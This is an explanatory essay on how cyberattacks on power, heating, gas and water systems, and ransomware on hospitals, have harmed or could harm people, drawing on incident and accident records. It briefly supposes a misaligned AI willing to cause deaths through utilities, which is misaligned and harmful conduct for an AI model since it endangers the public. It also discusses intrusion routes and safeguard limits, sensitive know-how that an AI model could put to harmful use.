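A controller is *exposed* if anyone on the internet can reach it without first getting through a company's network. After the April 2026 advisory, Censys, a firm that scans the whole internet for such devices, looked for exposed controllers made by Rockwell Automation. The security blog infosecge reports that Censys found 5,219, nearly 3,900 of them in the United States. In 2024, Censys had counted about 145,000 exposed industrial control services of all makes worldwide.

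Neither figure counts the pumps an attacker could turn off, because some of the devices run a car wash or a greenhouse, some only report readings, and some are decoys that researchers set up to study attackers. The counts also miss equipment behind company networks or on private mobile networks, and attackers have got into both kinds. The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, so even if each American device belonged to a different water system, most systems would not have one. An attacker targeting a particular house may therefore find that its water company has left nothing exposed, but an attacker willing to cut off any town's water has thousands of devices to try.

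### Ukraine's power grid, 2015 and 2016

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, operators at an electricity company in western Ukraine watched the cursor on one of their screens move by itself and open circuit breakers. Attackers had broken into the office computers of three regional distribution companies months earlier and from there had reached the control systems. About 225,000 customer accounts, often covering whole households, lost power for one to six hours.

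Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway reconstructed the attack in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). As well as opening the breakers, the attackers wrecked the devices that linked substations to the control rooms and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage. The companies restored power by sending staff to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and had to run parts of the network manually for months. No injuries were reported. It was the first blackout that investigators publicly attributed to a cyberattack, and the attackers carried out the whole attack over networks.

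The second attack came just before midnight on 17 December 2016 and hit a single transmission substation outside Kyiv. Part of the city lost power for about an hour, reportedly a fifth of Kyiv's consumption at the time. Again, no injuries were reported. The outage was shorter than the one in 2015 and affected far fewer people, but the method was more advanced. The attackers in 2015 had opened breakers by clicking on them, whereas the software used in 2016, which the security firm ESET named Industroyer, could send the commands itself.

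In a 2019 reassessment, Joe Slowik of the industrial security company Dragos argued that the attackers also tried to disable relays that protect the substation's equipment, so that restoring the power might damage it. That attempt failed, apparently because of mistakes in the software. If Slowik is right, a more competent version could have done much more harm than a one-hour outage, though the failure is also evidence that attacks on unfamiliar equipment often go wrong.

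### Lviv's heating, January 2024

Many Ukrainian cities heat apartments from a central plant that pumps hot water to whole districts. On 22 January 2024, with temperatures below freezing, attackers interfered with the controllers of a heating company in Lviv. More than 600 apartment buildings lost heating, and repairs took almost two days.

Dragos described the attack that July and named the software FrostyGoop. The attackers had got into the company's network about nine months before the attack, through a router that faced the internet. They then made the heating controllers report false temperatures, which is like altering the reading in the water tower example. The pumps and controllers followed their programs and sent cold water to the radiators.

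This is the closest case on record to the one the owner of the disconnected house has in mind. A flat in Lviv with a keyed lock, a plain radiator and no internet connection would still have gone cold. Dragos did not report any injuries, but it wrote about the software and the controllers and did not examine hospital admissions or deaths in the affected buildings.

### Polish energy sites, December 2025

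On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large combined heat and power plant, which makes electricity and uses the leftover heat to warm homes. CERT Polska compared the attacks to arson because the attackers tried to destroy things and asked for no money. It also suspected that a language model had written part of one of the destructive programs.

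At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the controllers in the substations, so the grid companies could no longer monitor or control the sites. The turbines and panels kept generating, and no customer lost power. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation. It also found that the grid would have stayed stable at the time even if all 30 sites had stopped at once.

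The large plant supplied heat to nearly half a million customers. The attackers stole data there for months and then tried to spread a *wiper*, a program that destroys the files on a computer. The plant's security software blocked it, and the plant kept supplying heat.

An attack on a second heat plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents, became public only in August 2026. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the attackers got much further there. At about seven in the morning, they stopped several controllers and set passwords on them. This shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats water for the plant's own use. At about half past seven, while the attackers were still in the network, staff began to recover by resetting the controllers and reloading saved copies of their programs. Customers did not lose heat or electricity.

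The attackers entered this plant through a controller that was not on the public internet. It had a SIM card for a private mobile network, which the local grid company ran to communicate with the sites connected to its grid. The attackers broke into a wind farm, found that its router was on the same network, and crossed from there to the heat plant. CERT Polska knew of no earlier real attack that had used such a network, but found the same weak configuration at many Polish organisations. The FBI and EPA recommend private networks of this kind, among other measures, to American water utilities. These networks are safer than connecting devices directly to the public internet, but a device on one is not air-gapped, and its safety depends on every other site that shares the network.

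The plant's staff at first blamed the shutdown on contractors who were doing maintenance at the time. CERT Polska investigated only because it already knew about the other attacks that day, and it needed more than three months to work out what had happened. A shutdown with no other attacks around it might never be investigated as a possible attack, so the public record probably leaves some attacks out.

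Investigators agree that the attackers were Russian but disagree about which agency they worked for. CERT Polska linked them to a group associated with the FSB, Russia's security service (Paganini, 2026, *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*). Dragos and ESET suggested that Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, may have been involved (Rescana, *CERT Polska Report*). Western governments hold Sandworm responsible for both Ukrainian blackouts.

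### American water systems in 2026

In late 2023, a group called CyberAv3ngers, which the US government links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, hacked at least 75 industrial devices and put anti-Israel messages on screens, including one at a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The attacks described in the April 2026 advisory were more ambitious. Since at least March, attackers whom the agencies considered Iranian had altered controllers' programs and the figures on operators' screens at water, energy and local government sites. A few victims suffered disruption and financial loss.

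The largest wave of attacks began on 26 July, during a war between the United States and Iran. Within two days, more than 30 water systems in Minnesota found malicious activity in their control equipment. Most kept the water running. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that crews in Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, operated the system throughout, with no effect on water levels or quality.

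The attack caused more disruption in Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, where it shut down the controls of the well and treatment plant, leaving only the water already in the tower. The city asked residents to use as little as possible. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours. The stored water gave staff time to find the problem before anyone's taps ran dry.

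Other places reported more than a lost connection. Clayton County, outside Atlanta, briefly told residents to boil their water after a pumping station failed overnight, and some New Jersey utilities switched to manual operation. By 30 July the FBI had reports from utilities in at least seven states, with effects including flooding and loss of pressure. At least one utility found that someone had altered its controllers' programs at several sites. CISA said the attacks had led to boil-water notices and forced some utilities to operate manually for long periods.

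The count continued to rise through August. At least a dozen states had reported attacks by 6 August, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. Attackers targeted more than 100 exposed systems in July, according to a CISA figure reported in SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026), but many of those systems suffered no loss of service. No agency has published the number of people who lost water or pressure, so the total harm to residents is uncertain.

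Utilities issue boil-water notices as a precaution when water pressure drops. Pressure inside a pipe keeps groundwater out, and if it falls, dirty water can seep in through cracks. The utility then has to test the supply and tell residents to boil water until the results arrive. CBS News' *Boil water advisory lifted for 3 Twin Cities suburbs following reported malfunction* describes an accident in the suburbs of Minneapolis, where a faulty valve in a water tower cut the pressure in three cities. Residents had to boil water for a little over a day, mostly because the samples needed 16 to 18 hours in an incubator, and the tests found no contamination. According to Star Tribune's *‘Perfect storm’ led to Twin Cities suburban boil water advisory*, Minnesota had had 13 such notices that year, all because of lost pressure.

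In most places where residents noticed anything, the attacks of 2026 therefore caused a problem that water utilities also deal with when a valve sticks or a main breaks. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* reports that officials found no evidence of unsafe drinking water. The number of places with that problem at the same time was unusual. Lee, who co-wrote the 2016 report on Ukraine and now heads Dragos, told McLaughlin that he could not recall another time with so many targets at once and real effects on operations. A state can send engineers and bottled water to one town, but it would struggle to send them to a hundred at the same time.

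### The dispute over who did it

The FBI and EPA did not name a culprit in their alert of 30 July. They also did not connect the activity in the seven states to the incidents in Minnesota (The Hacker News, 2026). American intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was probably responsible for the Minnesota attacks, according to *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). President Trump rejected this and blamed Minnesota's own government, which he called "grossly incompetent". Schneier (2026) quotes him in *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems* and asks whether the other six states had hacked themselves as well.

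Reports also conflict over whether anyone claimed the attacks. McLaughlin wrote on 12 August that CyberAv3ngers had not claimed them, while *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that it had. The group may have done so after McLaughlin's article, but such groups have an interest in exaggerating what they did. The timing, the choice of target and the earlier advisory make Iran the most likely culprit, though the government has published little of its evidence.

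Industrial Cyber Brief's *Pro-Iran group moves from defacing displays to controlling water-sector controllers* (1 December 2026) summarises a report that CyberAv3ngers had begun taking control of equipment at American water systems. The digest marks the claim as unconfirmed, names no utility and describes no effect on the water supply.

Most of these attacks seem to have needed little skill, which matters more than who the attackers were when judging what an AI could do. Many of the controllers were connected directly to a mobile modem, and some still had the manufacturer's default password. The attackers of the Ukrainian and Polish targets spent weeks or months inside the systems before they acted, but whoever attacked the water systems could work through a list of exposed devices, a repetitive task well suited to software.

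### Smaller cases in Britain and Scandinavia

In August 2026 the *Telegraph* reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. This is the longest shutdown among the cases here, but the evidence for it is the thinnest. The government told reporters that the incident affected "a small-scale energy generator" and never put the wider energy system at risk (The Irish Times, 2026), but it did not name the plant or explain how the attackers had stopped it. SecurityWeek found that other newspapers relied largely on the *Telegraph*'s account, and that the official bodies that would normally comment had provided almost no information.

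There were no reports that customers lost power or anyone was hurt. A national grid routinely makes up for the loss of a small generator by drawing more power from others, so people living near the plant would probably have noticed nothing. The government still briefed the heads of energy companies on how to protect their sites, according to Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*.

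Newsday lists three more attacks that Scandinavian authorities have blamed on Russia or pro-Russian groups. One was on a Swedish heating plant. In Norway, in April 2025, hackers opened a valve at a dam and released extra water for about four hours, though the river below could easily carry it and nobody was hurt. In Denmark, in 2024, an attacker changed the pressure at a small waterworks until pipes burst, leaving some houses without water for several hours. Hughes, the operator in Vermont, had told McLaughlin that a hacker might be able to burst pipes, and the Danish attack supports this. He also thought poisoning the water remotely would be difficult, which no confirmed attack has tested.

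### Whether anyone has died

No government, utility or independent investigator is known to have attributed a death to a cyberattack on an electricity, gas, water or heating supply. The public accounts of the attacks in Ukraine, Poland, the United States, Britain and Scandinavia don't mention any injuries. But there is strong evidence, from several governments and from companies that examined the damaged machines, that attackers can get into electricity, heating and water systems and stop equipment.

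The outages were also short. Households in Lviv went without heat for about two days, and in the other cases where a supply failed, it was usually back within hours. The length of an outage doesn't by itself show whether anyone was in danger, but most healthy adults can safely go without heat or water for a few hours.

The attackers may have held back too. Most appear to have worked for governments or with their approval, and a state that kills civilians in another country through its water supply risks a military response. That risk would not necessarily deter a misaligned AI or an individual who wanted to cause deaths. The absence of deaths so far is therefore better evidence about the attackers of the past decade than about how much this equipment can harm people.

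Some deaths may also have gone uncounted. If an elderly person with a weak heart dies in a cold flat, the death certificate will probably list heart failure and not mention the heating controller. War makes the effect of a cyberattack even harder to isolate. When Russian attackers caused another outage in Ukraine in October 2022, missiles were also hitting the country's power system.

Investigators have linked a hospital patient's death to a cyberattack. In June 2024 criminals disabled the computers of Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals. A patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the disruption, and a year later the hospital trust confirmed that a long wait for a test result had been one of several contributing factors. The trust could establish this because it had the patient's records and reviewed the care in detail. None of the published reports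 on attacks against utilities describes a comparable review of the people who lost their supply.

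## How a utility failure injures people in a house with no connected devices

Nobody has published a review of that kind after an attack on a utility, so the best evidence of what a failed supply does to people comes from accidents and bad weather. No attacker caused the gas fires, blackouts or water poisonings described here, although criminals did cause the hospital cases on purpose. The accidents and weather events show what happens to a household once a supply goes wrong, but not that somebody could make it go wrong over a network.

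### Gas

On the afternoon of 13 September 2018, a natural gas accident caused fires and explosions in homes across three towns in the Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US pipeline accidents, explains the cause in *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019).

The gas mains there dated from the early 1900s and ran at about the pressure a cooker uses, roughly 0.5 pounds per square inch (psi). Gas reached the area at about 75 psi, and 14 regulator stations reduced the pressure. Each station had two regulators, which are valves that open when the pressure in the main falls and close when it rises. A small pipe called a sensing line carried the pressure in the main to each regulator.

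That day, a crew was replacing a cast-iron main with a plastic one, but the sensing lines of a nearby regulator station still ran to the old main. When the crew cut the old main off from the network shortly before four o'clock, its pressure dropped, and both of the station's regulators opened fully in response. High-pressure gas flowed into the mains still in use and on into people's homes. The regulators worked as designed, but they were responding to the pressure in a pipe that no longer supplied anyone. The PLC in the water tower example fails in the same way when a false reading causes it to leave the pump off.

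At 5:19 p.m. a gas worker measured 2.5 psi in a house near the site, roughly five times the normal pressure. A technician had turned down the flow at the station about 50 minutes earlier, so the pressure may well have been higher before that.

The extra pressure made ordinary appliances start fires. A gas burner's opening has a fixed size, so higher pressure pushes more gas through it and makes the flame taller. The same happens to a pilot light, the small flame that burns all the time in many older boilers and water heaters. A tall enough flame can set fire to whatever is nearby. The pressure can also blow the flame out, and gas then collects in the room until something ignites it. The NTSB describes both effects in a 1982 accident in Centralia, Missouri. In the Merrimack Valley, appliance fires did most of the damage, and gas explosions destroyed several homes.

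An 18-year-old man died when a house exploded and its chimney fell on the vehicle he was sitting in. Another 22 people went to hospital, including three firefighters. The fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings and destroyed at least five homes. The authorities asked more than 50,000 people to leave, and the electricity company cut the power so that nothing electrical would ignite the gas. Some of those who went to hospital were unhurt but could not continue their medical treatment at home without electricity and gas. Most customers did not get their gas back until December, and about 2,300 families moved into hotels, apartments and trailers in the meantime.

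A gas hob lit with a match would have received gas at the same pressure as any other appliance on those mains. A pressure regulator at the house would have protected it much more than the lack of an internet connection. Where the mains run at high pressure, each customer's meter has its own regulator, with a device that limits the pressure if the regulator fails. The NTSB considers it highly unlikely that too much pressure in such a main would affect many customers. Old low-pressure mains usually have no such protection at the house, so the danger depends partly on the type of main in the street, which the householder probably doesn't know.

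A small rise in gas pressure can start a fire. In East Boston in 1983, a flooded regulator let the pressure rise from about 0.25 psi to a little over 0.6, and the gas destroyed a restaurant and two homes. Nobody was hurt, and many residents woke to the sound and smell of escaping gas. The NTSB lists seven accidents of this kind before 2018, one of which killed four people in Chicago in 1992. Including the death in the Merrimack Valley, the total is five deaths in eight accidents over about 50 years. Accidents like these can burn down many buildings, but most people get out in time.

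The causes of the earlier accidents included workers' mistakes, a bulldozer and a broken water main, and none involved a computer network. In the Merrimack Valley, the company's control room in Ohio received a pressure alarm at 4:04 p.m., but its system could only monitor the pressure, not control the valves, so an intruder in that system could not have opened them either. Some other gas companies, however, can operate valves remotely.

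### Electricity and heat

A power cut stops most heating systems, including many that burn gas. A typical gas boiler needs mains electricity to light its burner, pump hot water to the radiators and run its controls. The dial thermostat in the disconnected house can't keep the heating running, because it only switches the boiler on and off.

In February 2021 a winter storm brought record cold to Texas, and the power grid was not ready for it. Equipment froze at power stations and at the gas wells that supplied many of them, just as people were turning up their heating. The grid operator ordered utilities to cut off customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. Utilities normally rotate such cuts between districts, but these cuts were too large for that, and millions of people had no power for days (WGCU, 2022).

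The Texas health department eventually counted 246 deaths. The table shows the causes, which come from Insurance Journal (2022). The details of the cold and carbon monoxide deaths come from FOX 4's *Texas DSHS reports higher death toll from February winter storm*.

| Cause | Deaths | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 161 | Hypothermia in 158 cases and frostbite in three |
| Existing illness | 25 | Included people who lost dialysis or oxygen treatment |
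| Road accidents | 22 | Hazardous road conditions |
| Carbon monoxide | 19 | Generators, grills, heaters and vehicles |
| Fire | 10 | |
| Falls | 9 | |

These figures cover the storm as well as the blackout. Icy roads and pavements would have killed some people even if the power had stayed on.

Most of the people who died of cold were old, and 125 were 60 or over. Hypothermia begins when body temperature falls below about 35°C. Older people produce less heat by shivering and may not notice how cold they are. Hypothermia also causes confusion, so someone living alone may not think to put on a coat or phone for help. Because a house takes hours or days to cool down, two hours without heating would harm almost nobody, but four days can kill someone who is frail.

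The true toll was probably higher than the official one. In May 2021, BuzzFeed News estimated that about 700 more people died in Texas during the worst week than would be expected in a normal year, with a range of 426 to 978. That was four or five times the official count at the time, which was 151 (Svitek, 2022). The state has since raised its count to 246, so the estimate is now nearly three times the official figure.

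The gap exists mainly because the two methods count different deaths. The state counted a death only when a doctor or other medical certifier had confirmed its link to the storm. That could leave out people with heart disease, because cold raises blood pressure and strains the heart even without hypothermia. The BuzzFeed News estimate includes such deaths, but it also includes deaths from anything else that raised the total that week. It depends on an estimate of how many people would have died anyway, which was harder than usual to make during the COVID-19 pandemic. Still, even the low end of its range is well above the state's count of 246.

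Texas had about 29 million people, so 700 deaths would be about one in 40,000. That many deaths is a disaster, but nearly everyone survived one of the worst blackouts in recent American history. The risk was much higher for people who were old, ill or alone.

### Carbon monoxide

The carbon monoxide deaths were only 8% of the official Texas toll, but they are the closest match to the householder's argument. People died because of the cars, grills and generators they were using, and those machines did not need a network connection to kill them. The path from the power cut to the injury usually goes like this:

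1. The power fails and the heating stops.
2. As the house gets colder, the people in it look for another source of heat or electricity.
3. They bring a charcoal grill indoors, start a generator in or near the house, or run the car in an attached garage.
4. The engine or the charcoal gives off carbon monoxide, which builds up because the doors and windows are shut to keep the heat in.
5. The gas takes the place of oxygen in their blood. They get a headache and feel sleepy, and may pass out before they realise what is wrong.

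One family in Houston sat in their car in the attached garage with the engine running to keep warm. The mother and her seven-year-old daughter died, while the father and son survived. ProPublica, The Texas Tribune and NBC News jointly investigated the poisonings in 2021 and found that more than 1,400 people in Texas had gone to emergency rooms and clinics with carbon monoxide poisoning during the outage.

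The car in that garage could have been a 1980s model with no computer that an attacker could reach. The engine worked normally, and its exhaust was dangerous because the car was in a garage. If an attacker had caused the blackout, the physical harm would have been indirect in the strict sense, because the attacker would have controlled equipment at a power company and nothing in the house.

Carbon monoxide poisoning during a power cut is also easy to prevent. Running a generator outdoors and well away from the windows is much safer, and a battery-powered alarm will wake people while they can still get out. Both precautions depend on people knowing about the danger before the power fails. In *Nobody Warned Texans About the Public Health Risks of the Winter Storm*, local officials told the Texas Observer that they had no advance warning of the poisoning risk or of how large the outages would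 be. Carbon monoxide has no colour or smell, and Stevens and Ashley's *Fatal Weather-Related Carbon Monoxide Poisonings in the United States* describes it as a frequent danger after natural disasters because people turn to generators, fuel-burning heaters and vehicles.

An attacker who caused a utility failure could not choose the victims or be sure that anyone would be hurt. But if several million people lost their heat, some of them would probably bring a grill indoors to keep warm, which can cause carbon monoxide poisoning.

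### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

The Texas blackout happened during extreme cold, so the blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal better shows what losing power does in mild weather. It began at 12:33 p.m. and lasted about ten hours. An expert panel found technical causes, including grid oscillations and gaps in voltage control, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators. *Blackout in Spain*, a study of the emergency services, reports that Spain's grid operator ruled out cyberterrorism the day after the blackout.

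Eight people died as a direct result of the 2025 blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Euro Weekly News' *Spain’s 2025 blackout one year on* (2026) describes several of the cases. In Galicia, a couple aged 81 and 77 and their 56-year-old son ran a generator indoors to power medical equipment, and the fumes killed all three. In Madrid, a candle started a fire that killed a woman. Others died when their home oxygen machines or ventilators stopped, including a 77-year-old in Portugal whose ventilator battery ran out before help arrived.

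A power outage can kill people even when it isn't cold. A home ventilator may have no network connection, but its user can die within minutes of its battery running out. An outage of a few hours is an emergency for someone who depends on a ventilator. A spare battery or an ambulance that arrived in time would prevent such a death.

Two studies looked for further deaths that nobody had linked to the blackout. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used Spain's daily death records to estimate that 147 more people than expected died there over three days, an increase of 4.2%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more, so the figures are consistent with no increase. The increase was clearer among people aged 65 to 84, with 94 extra deaths.

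*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* used a different statistical model, which accounted for temperature and holidays. It found few extra deaths on the day of the blackout but 167 in Spain over the next two days, with a range of 28 to 300. It found no clear increase in Portugal. People who missed treatment or became sicker during the outage could plausibly have died a day or two later.

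The two totals are close, but the studies differ on who died. One found the clearest increase in deaths among people aged 65 to 84, and the other among women aged 85 and over, which is a reason for caution about both estimates. If either total is roughly right, about 20 people died in Spain for each death the authorities confirmed. That would be about three or four deaths per million people, a much lower rate than in Texas.

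Heat can be as dangerous as cold. The August 2003 blackout in New York City, which also began as a technical failure, left people without air conditioning or lifts for roughly a day in hot weather. In *Lights Out* (2012), Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that deaths in the city rose by 28%, about 90 more than expected.

These studies also show how hard it would be to detect similar deaths after an attack like the one on Lviv's heating. The Spanish records cover about 48 million people, and García-García and colleagues still could not be sure that total deaths had risen. The same percentage increase among the residents of 600 apartment buildings over two days would probably amount to less than one extra death. An increase that small would not show up in statistics and could be found only by reviewing individual cases.

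### Water

Losing the water supply altogether is less immediately dangerous than losing heat in winter, because most people have something to drink in the house and a town can bring in bottled water or tankers. But the supply also feeds fire hydrants, and some patients need clean water for dialysis at home. A long outage is harder on people who can't carry water up several flights of stairs.

When water pressure falls but the taps still run, people may keep drinking the water. In most places where the 2026 attacks affected residents, the worst result was low pressure or a notice to boil water, and nobody reported an outbreak. An outbreak in Cabool, Missouri, in the winter of 1989–90 shows why utilities issue those notices. The town did not chlorinate its water. During a very cold spell, two water mains broke and workers replaced dozens of frozen meters, which gave dirty water a way into the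 pipes. David Swerdlow and colleagues, who investigated the outbreak, reported in a 1992 article in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that 243 people fell ill with a dangerous strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, 32 went to hospital and four died. New cases fell quickly after officials told people to boil their water and began chlorinating the supply.

Chlorine would probably have prevented most of those cases, but a utility can have chlorination equipment and still fail to use it properly. In May 2000, heavy rain washed bacteria from cattle manure into a well in Walkerton, Ontario, a town of about 5,000 people. The operators had not been adding enough chlorine and had entered false readings in their records for years. More than 2,000 people fell ill and seven died. A public inquiry found that the well needed continuous monitors for chlorine and cloudiness, which would have prevented the outbreak.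 It also found that the utility's manager had hidden bad test results from health officials, which delayed the warning to residents.

Walkerton was a case of negligence, but it shows how a false record can do harm. Residents could not tell that the water was unsafe, and the health officials who could have warned them had the wrong information. A false reading on a control screen could similarly delay a warning, unless somebody also tested the water by hand.

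Adding too much of a chemical to the water is the accident closest to the one people feared in Oldsmar. In May 1992, a faulty water system in Hooper Bay, Alaska, released far too much fluoride, which many utilities add in small amounts to protect teeth. In *Acute Fluoride Poisoning from a Public Water System* (1994), Bradford Gessner and colleagues reported that a sample from the well contained 150 milligrams of fluoride per litre, compared with 1.1 in the village's other water system. They estimated that 296 people had been poisoned, one of whom died. They blamed an unreliable control system, a fault that let concentrated fluoride flow into the well, and a failure to respond to earlier high readings.

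This accident shows that a dosing fault can kill someone through an ordinary tap. It happened in a village whose very small water system had little water to dilute the chemical and few staff to notice the problem. An attacker would need to find a plant with similar weaknesses, and no confirmed attack has poisoned anyone in this way.

The right response also depends on what is in the water. Boiling kills the bacteria that made people ill in Cabool and Walkerton, but it doesn't remove fluoride, and it leaves the fluoride slightly more concentrated as water evaporates. A household with an electric cooker can't boil water during a blackout, so a power failure can make bacterial contamination more dangerous.

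### Hospitals

People who live in a house with no connected devices may still need a hospital, and hospitals depend on networks for test results, scans, patient records and drug doses. Hospitals are also frequent targets of *ransomware*, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays the attackers. Attackers can carry out these attacks over a network without controlling any machine near a patient. There is stronger evidence of deaths from these attacks than from attacks on any utility.

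*Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, gives the most detailed estimate. It identified 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021, and matched them with the records of Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. In the first week of an attack, the number of patients treated fell by 17 to 25%, partly because hospitals sent ambulances elsewhere.

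Death rates are hard to compare because fewer patients come in during an attack, and those who do may be more or less ill than usual. The study therefore compared people who were already in hospital when the attack began with patients who had been admitted and discharged in the previous five weeks. People still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have gone home, so the study made the same comparison at similar hospitals in the same state that were not attacked. The difference between the two comparisons is the estimated effect of the attack.

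The first version of the study found that the death rate rose by 0.77 percentage points, or 20.7%, which was not quite statistically significant. When the comparison group was hospitals that were attacked later, the increase was 36.0%. The final version, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), has stronger results. Its appendix reports an increase of 1.27 or 1.40 percentage points, depending on the comparison group, on a normal death rate of a little under 4%. That is an increase of 34 to 38%, or about one extra death for every 70 to 80 patients who were in hospital when the attack began.

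Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% ranges of about 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points for the first and 0.5 to 2.3 for the second. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowers the first estimate only slightly, to 1.15 points, but its range then just includes zero. The first version of the study also found no rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of the patients who died in hospital may have been so ill that they would have died within weeks anyway.

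The attacks probably raised the death rate, though by how much is uncertain. Hospitals can't predict an attack, so they can't have changed which patients they admitted in anticipation of one. The effect was also larger in the 31 attacks that, according to news reports, delayed care or diverted ambulances, as one would expect if the disruption caused the deaths.

Not every attack has had a measurable effect on deaths. When the WannaCry malicious software spread through English hospitals in May 2017, admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6%, but Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) found no difference in mortality in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*. The attack lasted only about a week, and they looked at deaths in emergency departments rather than among all patients already in hospital.

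A cyberattack on one hospital can also harm patients at others nearby. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined two emergency departments near a group of hospitals that was under attack for a month. More ambulances arrived, people waited longer, and more of them left without seeing a doctor. A related study found that survival in good neurological condition after a cardiac arrest outside hospital fell from 40% to 4.5% at neighbouring hospitals, according to the review *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*. These percentages are imprecise because two emergency departments see few such patients in a month. Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among patients already admitted to neighbouring hospitals, but most of those patients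 did not depend on an ambulance arriving within minutes.

A late blood test was one of several factors that contributed to the death linked to the attack on Synnovis, a London laboratory firm. The hospital trust refused to name the others, citing patient confidentiality, The Record reported in *Ransomware attack contributed to patient’s death, says Britain’s NHS*. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the patient would have lived if the result had come on time.

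Because of the same attack, the two worst-hit trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*. They also could not match donated blood to individual patients, so they had to use type O, which is safe for most people but in short supply. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025) cites a count of nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack. Patient care suffered in 170 of them, with one case of severe harm and 14 of moderate harm.

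### The house, the car and the mower

The house is still the most exposed of the three, but the danger depends more on who lives there than on which devices are connected. A healthy couple with warm clothes, some bottled water and a gas hob could get through a two-day power cut in winter with little more than discomfort. Someone on a ventilator in the same house might have only a few hours of battery. Gas at too high a pressure is the exception, because it can start a fire in anyone's kitchen before they notice a problem.

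A utility failure affects the car in fewer ways. Petrol station pumps need electricity, so the car's owner may be unable to fill it up or drive somewhere warm. There is little evidence that failed traffic signals have killed many people. The Texas road deaths were attributed to hazardous road conditions, and none of the deaths that Euro Weekly News describes in Spain and Portugal happened on the road. The clearest danger is running a car in a closed garage to keep warm, as people did in Texas.

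A utility failure is very unlikely to lead to an injury from the mower. Its engine also gives off carbon monoxide, so running it in a closed shed would be dangerous, but it would heat a room poorly and few people would think to use it that way.

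## Physical safeguards, manual operation and repair

In the Merrimack Valley and in Texas, people were in danger because of a fault that had already occurred in a supply. An attacker would first have to cause such a fault, and several things can prevent a hostile command from doing so. A pump may be too small to deliver a dangerous dose, or a separate system may shut the plant down. If neither prevents the fault, staff may still take over by hand or finish repairs before homes get cold.

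### Relief valves and regulators

Some of the most reliable safeguards are themselves disconnected devices. The relief valve on a hot-water tank has a spring that holds it shut until the water pushes hard enough to open it, which lets some water out. Like the cord-started mower, the valve has no receiver or processor for an AI to command. Gas and water companies use larger valves of the same kind, and an intruder who controlled every computer in the company still couldn't change the stiffness of their springs.

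Mechanical devices can fail in other ways. Both regulators in the Merrimack Valley measured the pressure in the same abandoned main, so neither could back up the other. A relief valve also has to be large enough to let water or gas out as fast as it comes in. Pipes burst when an attacker raised the pressure at the Danish waterworks in 2024, so any relief valves there were not enough.

### The lye setting at Oldsmar

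The plant in Oldsmar, Florida, where the lye setting jumped in February 2021, serves about 15,000 people. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) reconstructs the day from public accounts and treats the change as an attack. At about eight in the morning, an operator saw the cursor move slightly and thought nothing of it, because supervisors often logged in remotely. At half past one it moved again, and the setting for lye went from 100 parts per million to 11,100. (ProPublica gives the higher figure as 1,100, but the sheriff said 11,100.)

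Officials said the public had never been at risk. According to Connecticut Public's *FBI Called In After Hacker Tries To Poison Tampa-Area City's Water* (2021), the city manager, Al Braithwaite, said alarms throughout the system would have detected the change in the water's acidity. Officials also said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers. But the control software had not rejected the number. The plant treats salty groundwater that needs varying amounts of lye, so operators could choose from a wide range of settings.

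The pump's limited capacity may have been a better safeguard than the software. Motherboard's *Why Cybersecurity Experts Hate TeamViewer* cites an expert who said that most water systems physically can't move so much chemical so quickly. The Connecticut Department of Public Health's *Liquid Chemical Feed System Design and Installation Guidelines* (2008) has enough detail to check this for a typical plant. By its formula, treating a million gallons of water at 100 parts per million takes 834 pounds of chemical, while treating it at 11,100 parts per million takes about 92,600 pounds, or 42 tonnes.

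The guidelines recommend a pump that normally runs near the middle of its range. For a common type, that means half its full stroke and half its full speed, so it can deliver at most about four times the normal dose. With the setting 111 times too high, such a pump would produce about 400 parts per million. That could still irritate skin, but it is far below the dose set on the screen. Oldsmar's pumps may have been larger, because its water needed a wide range of doses.

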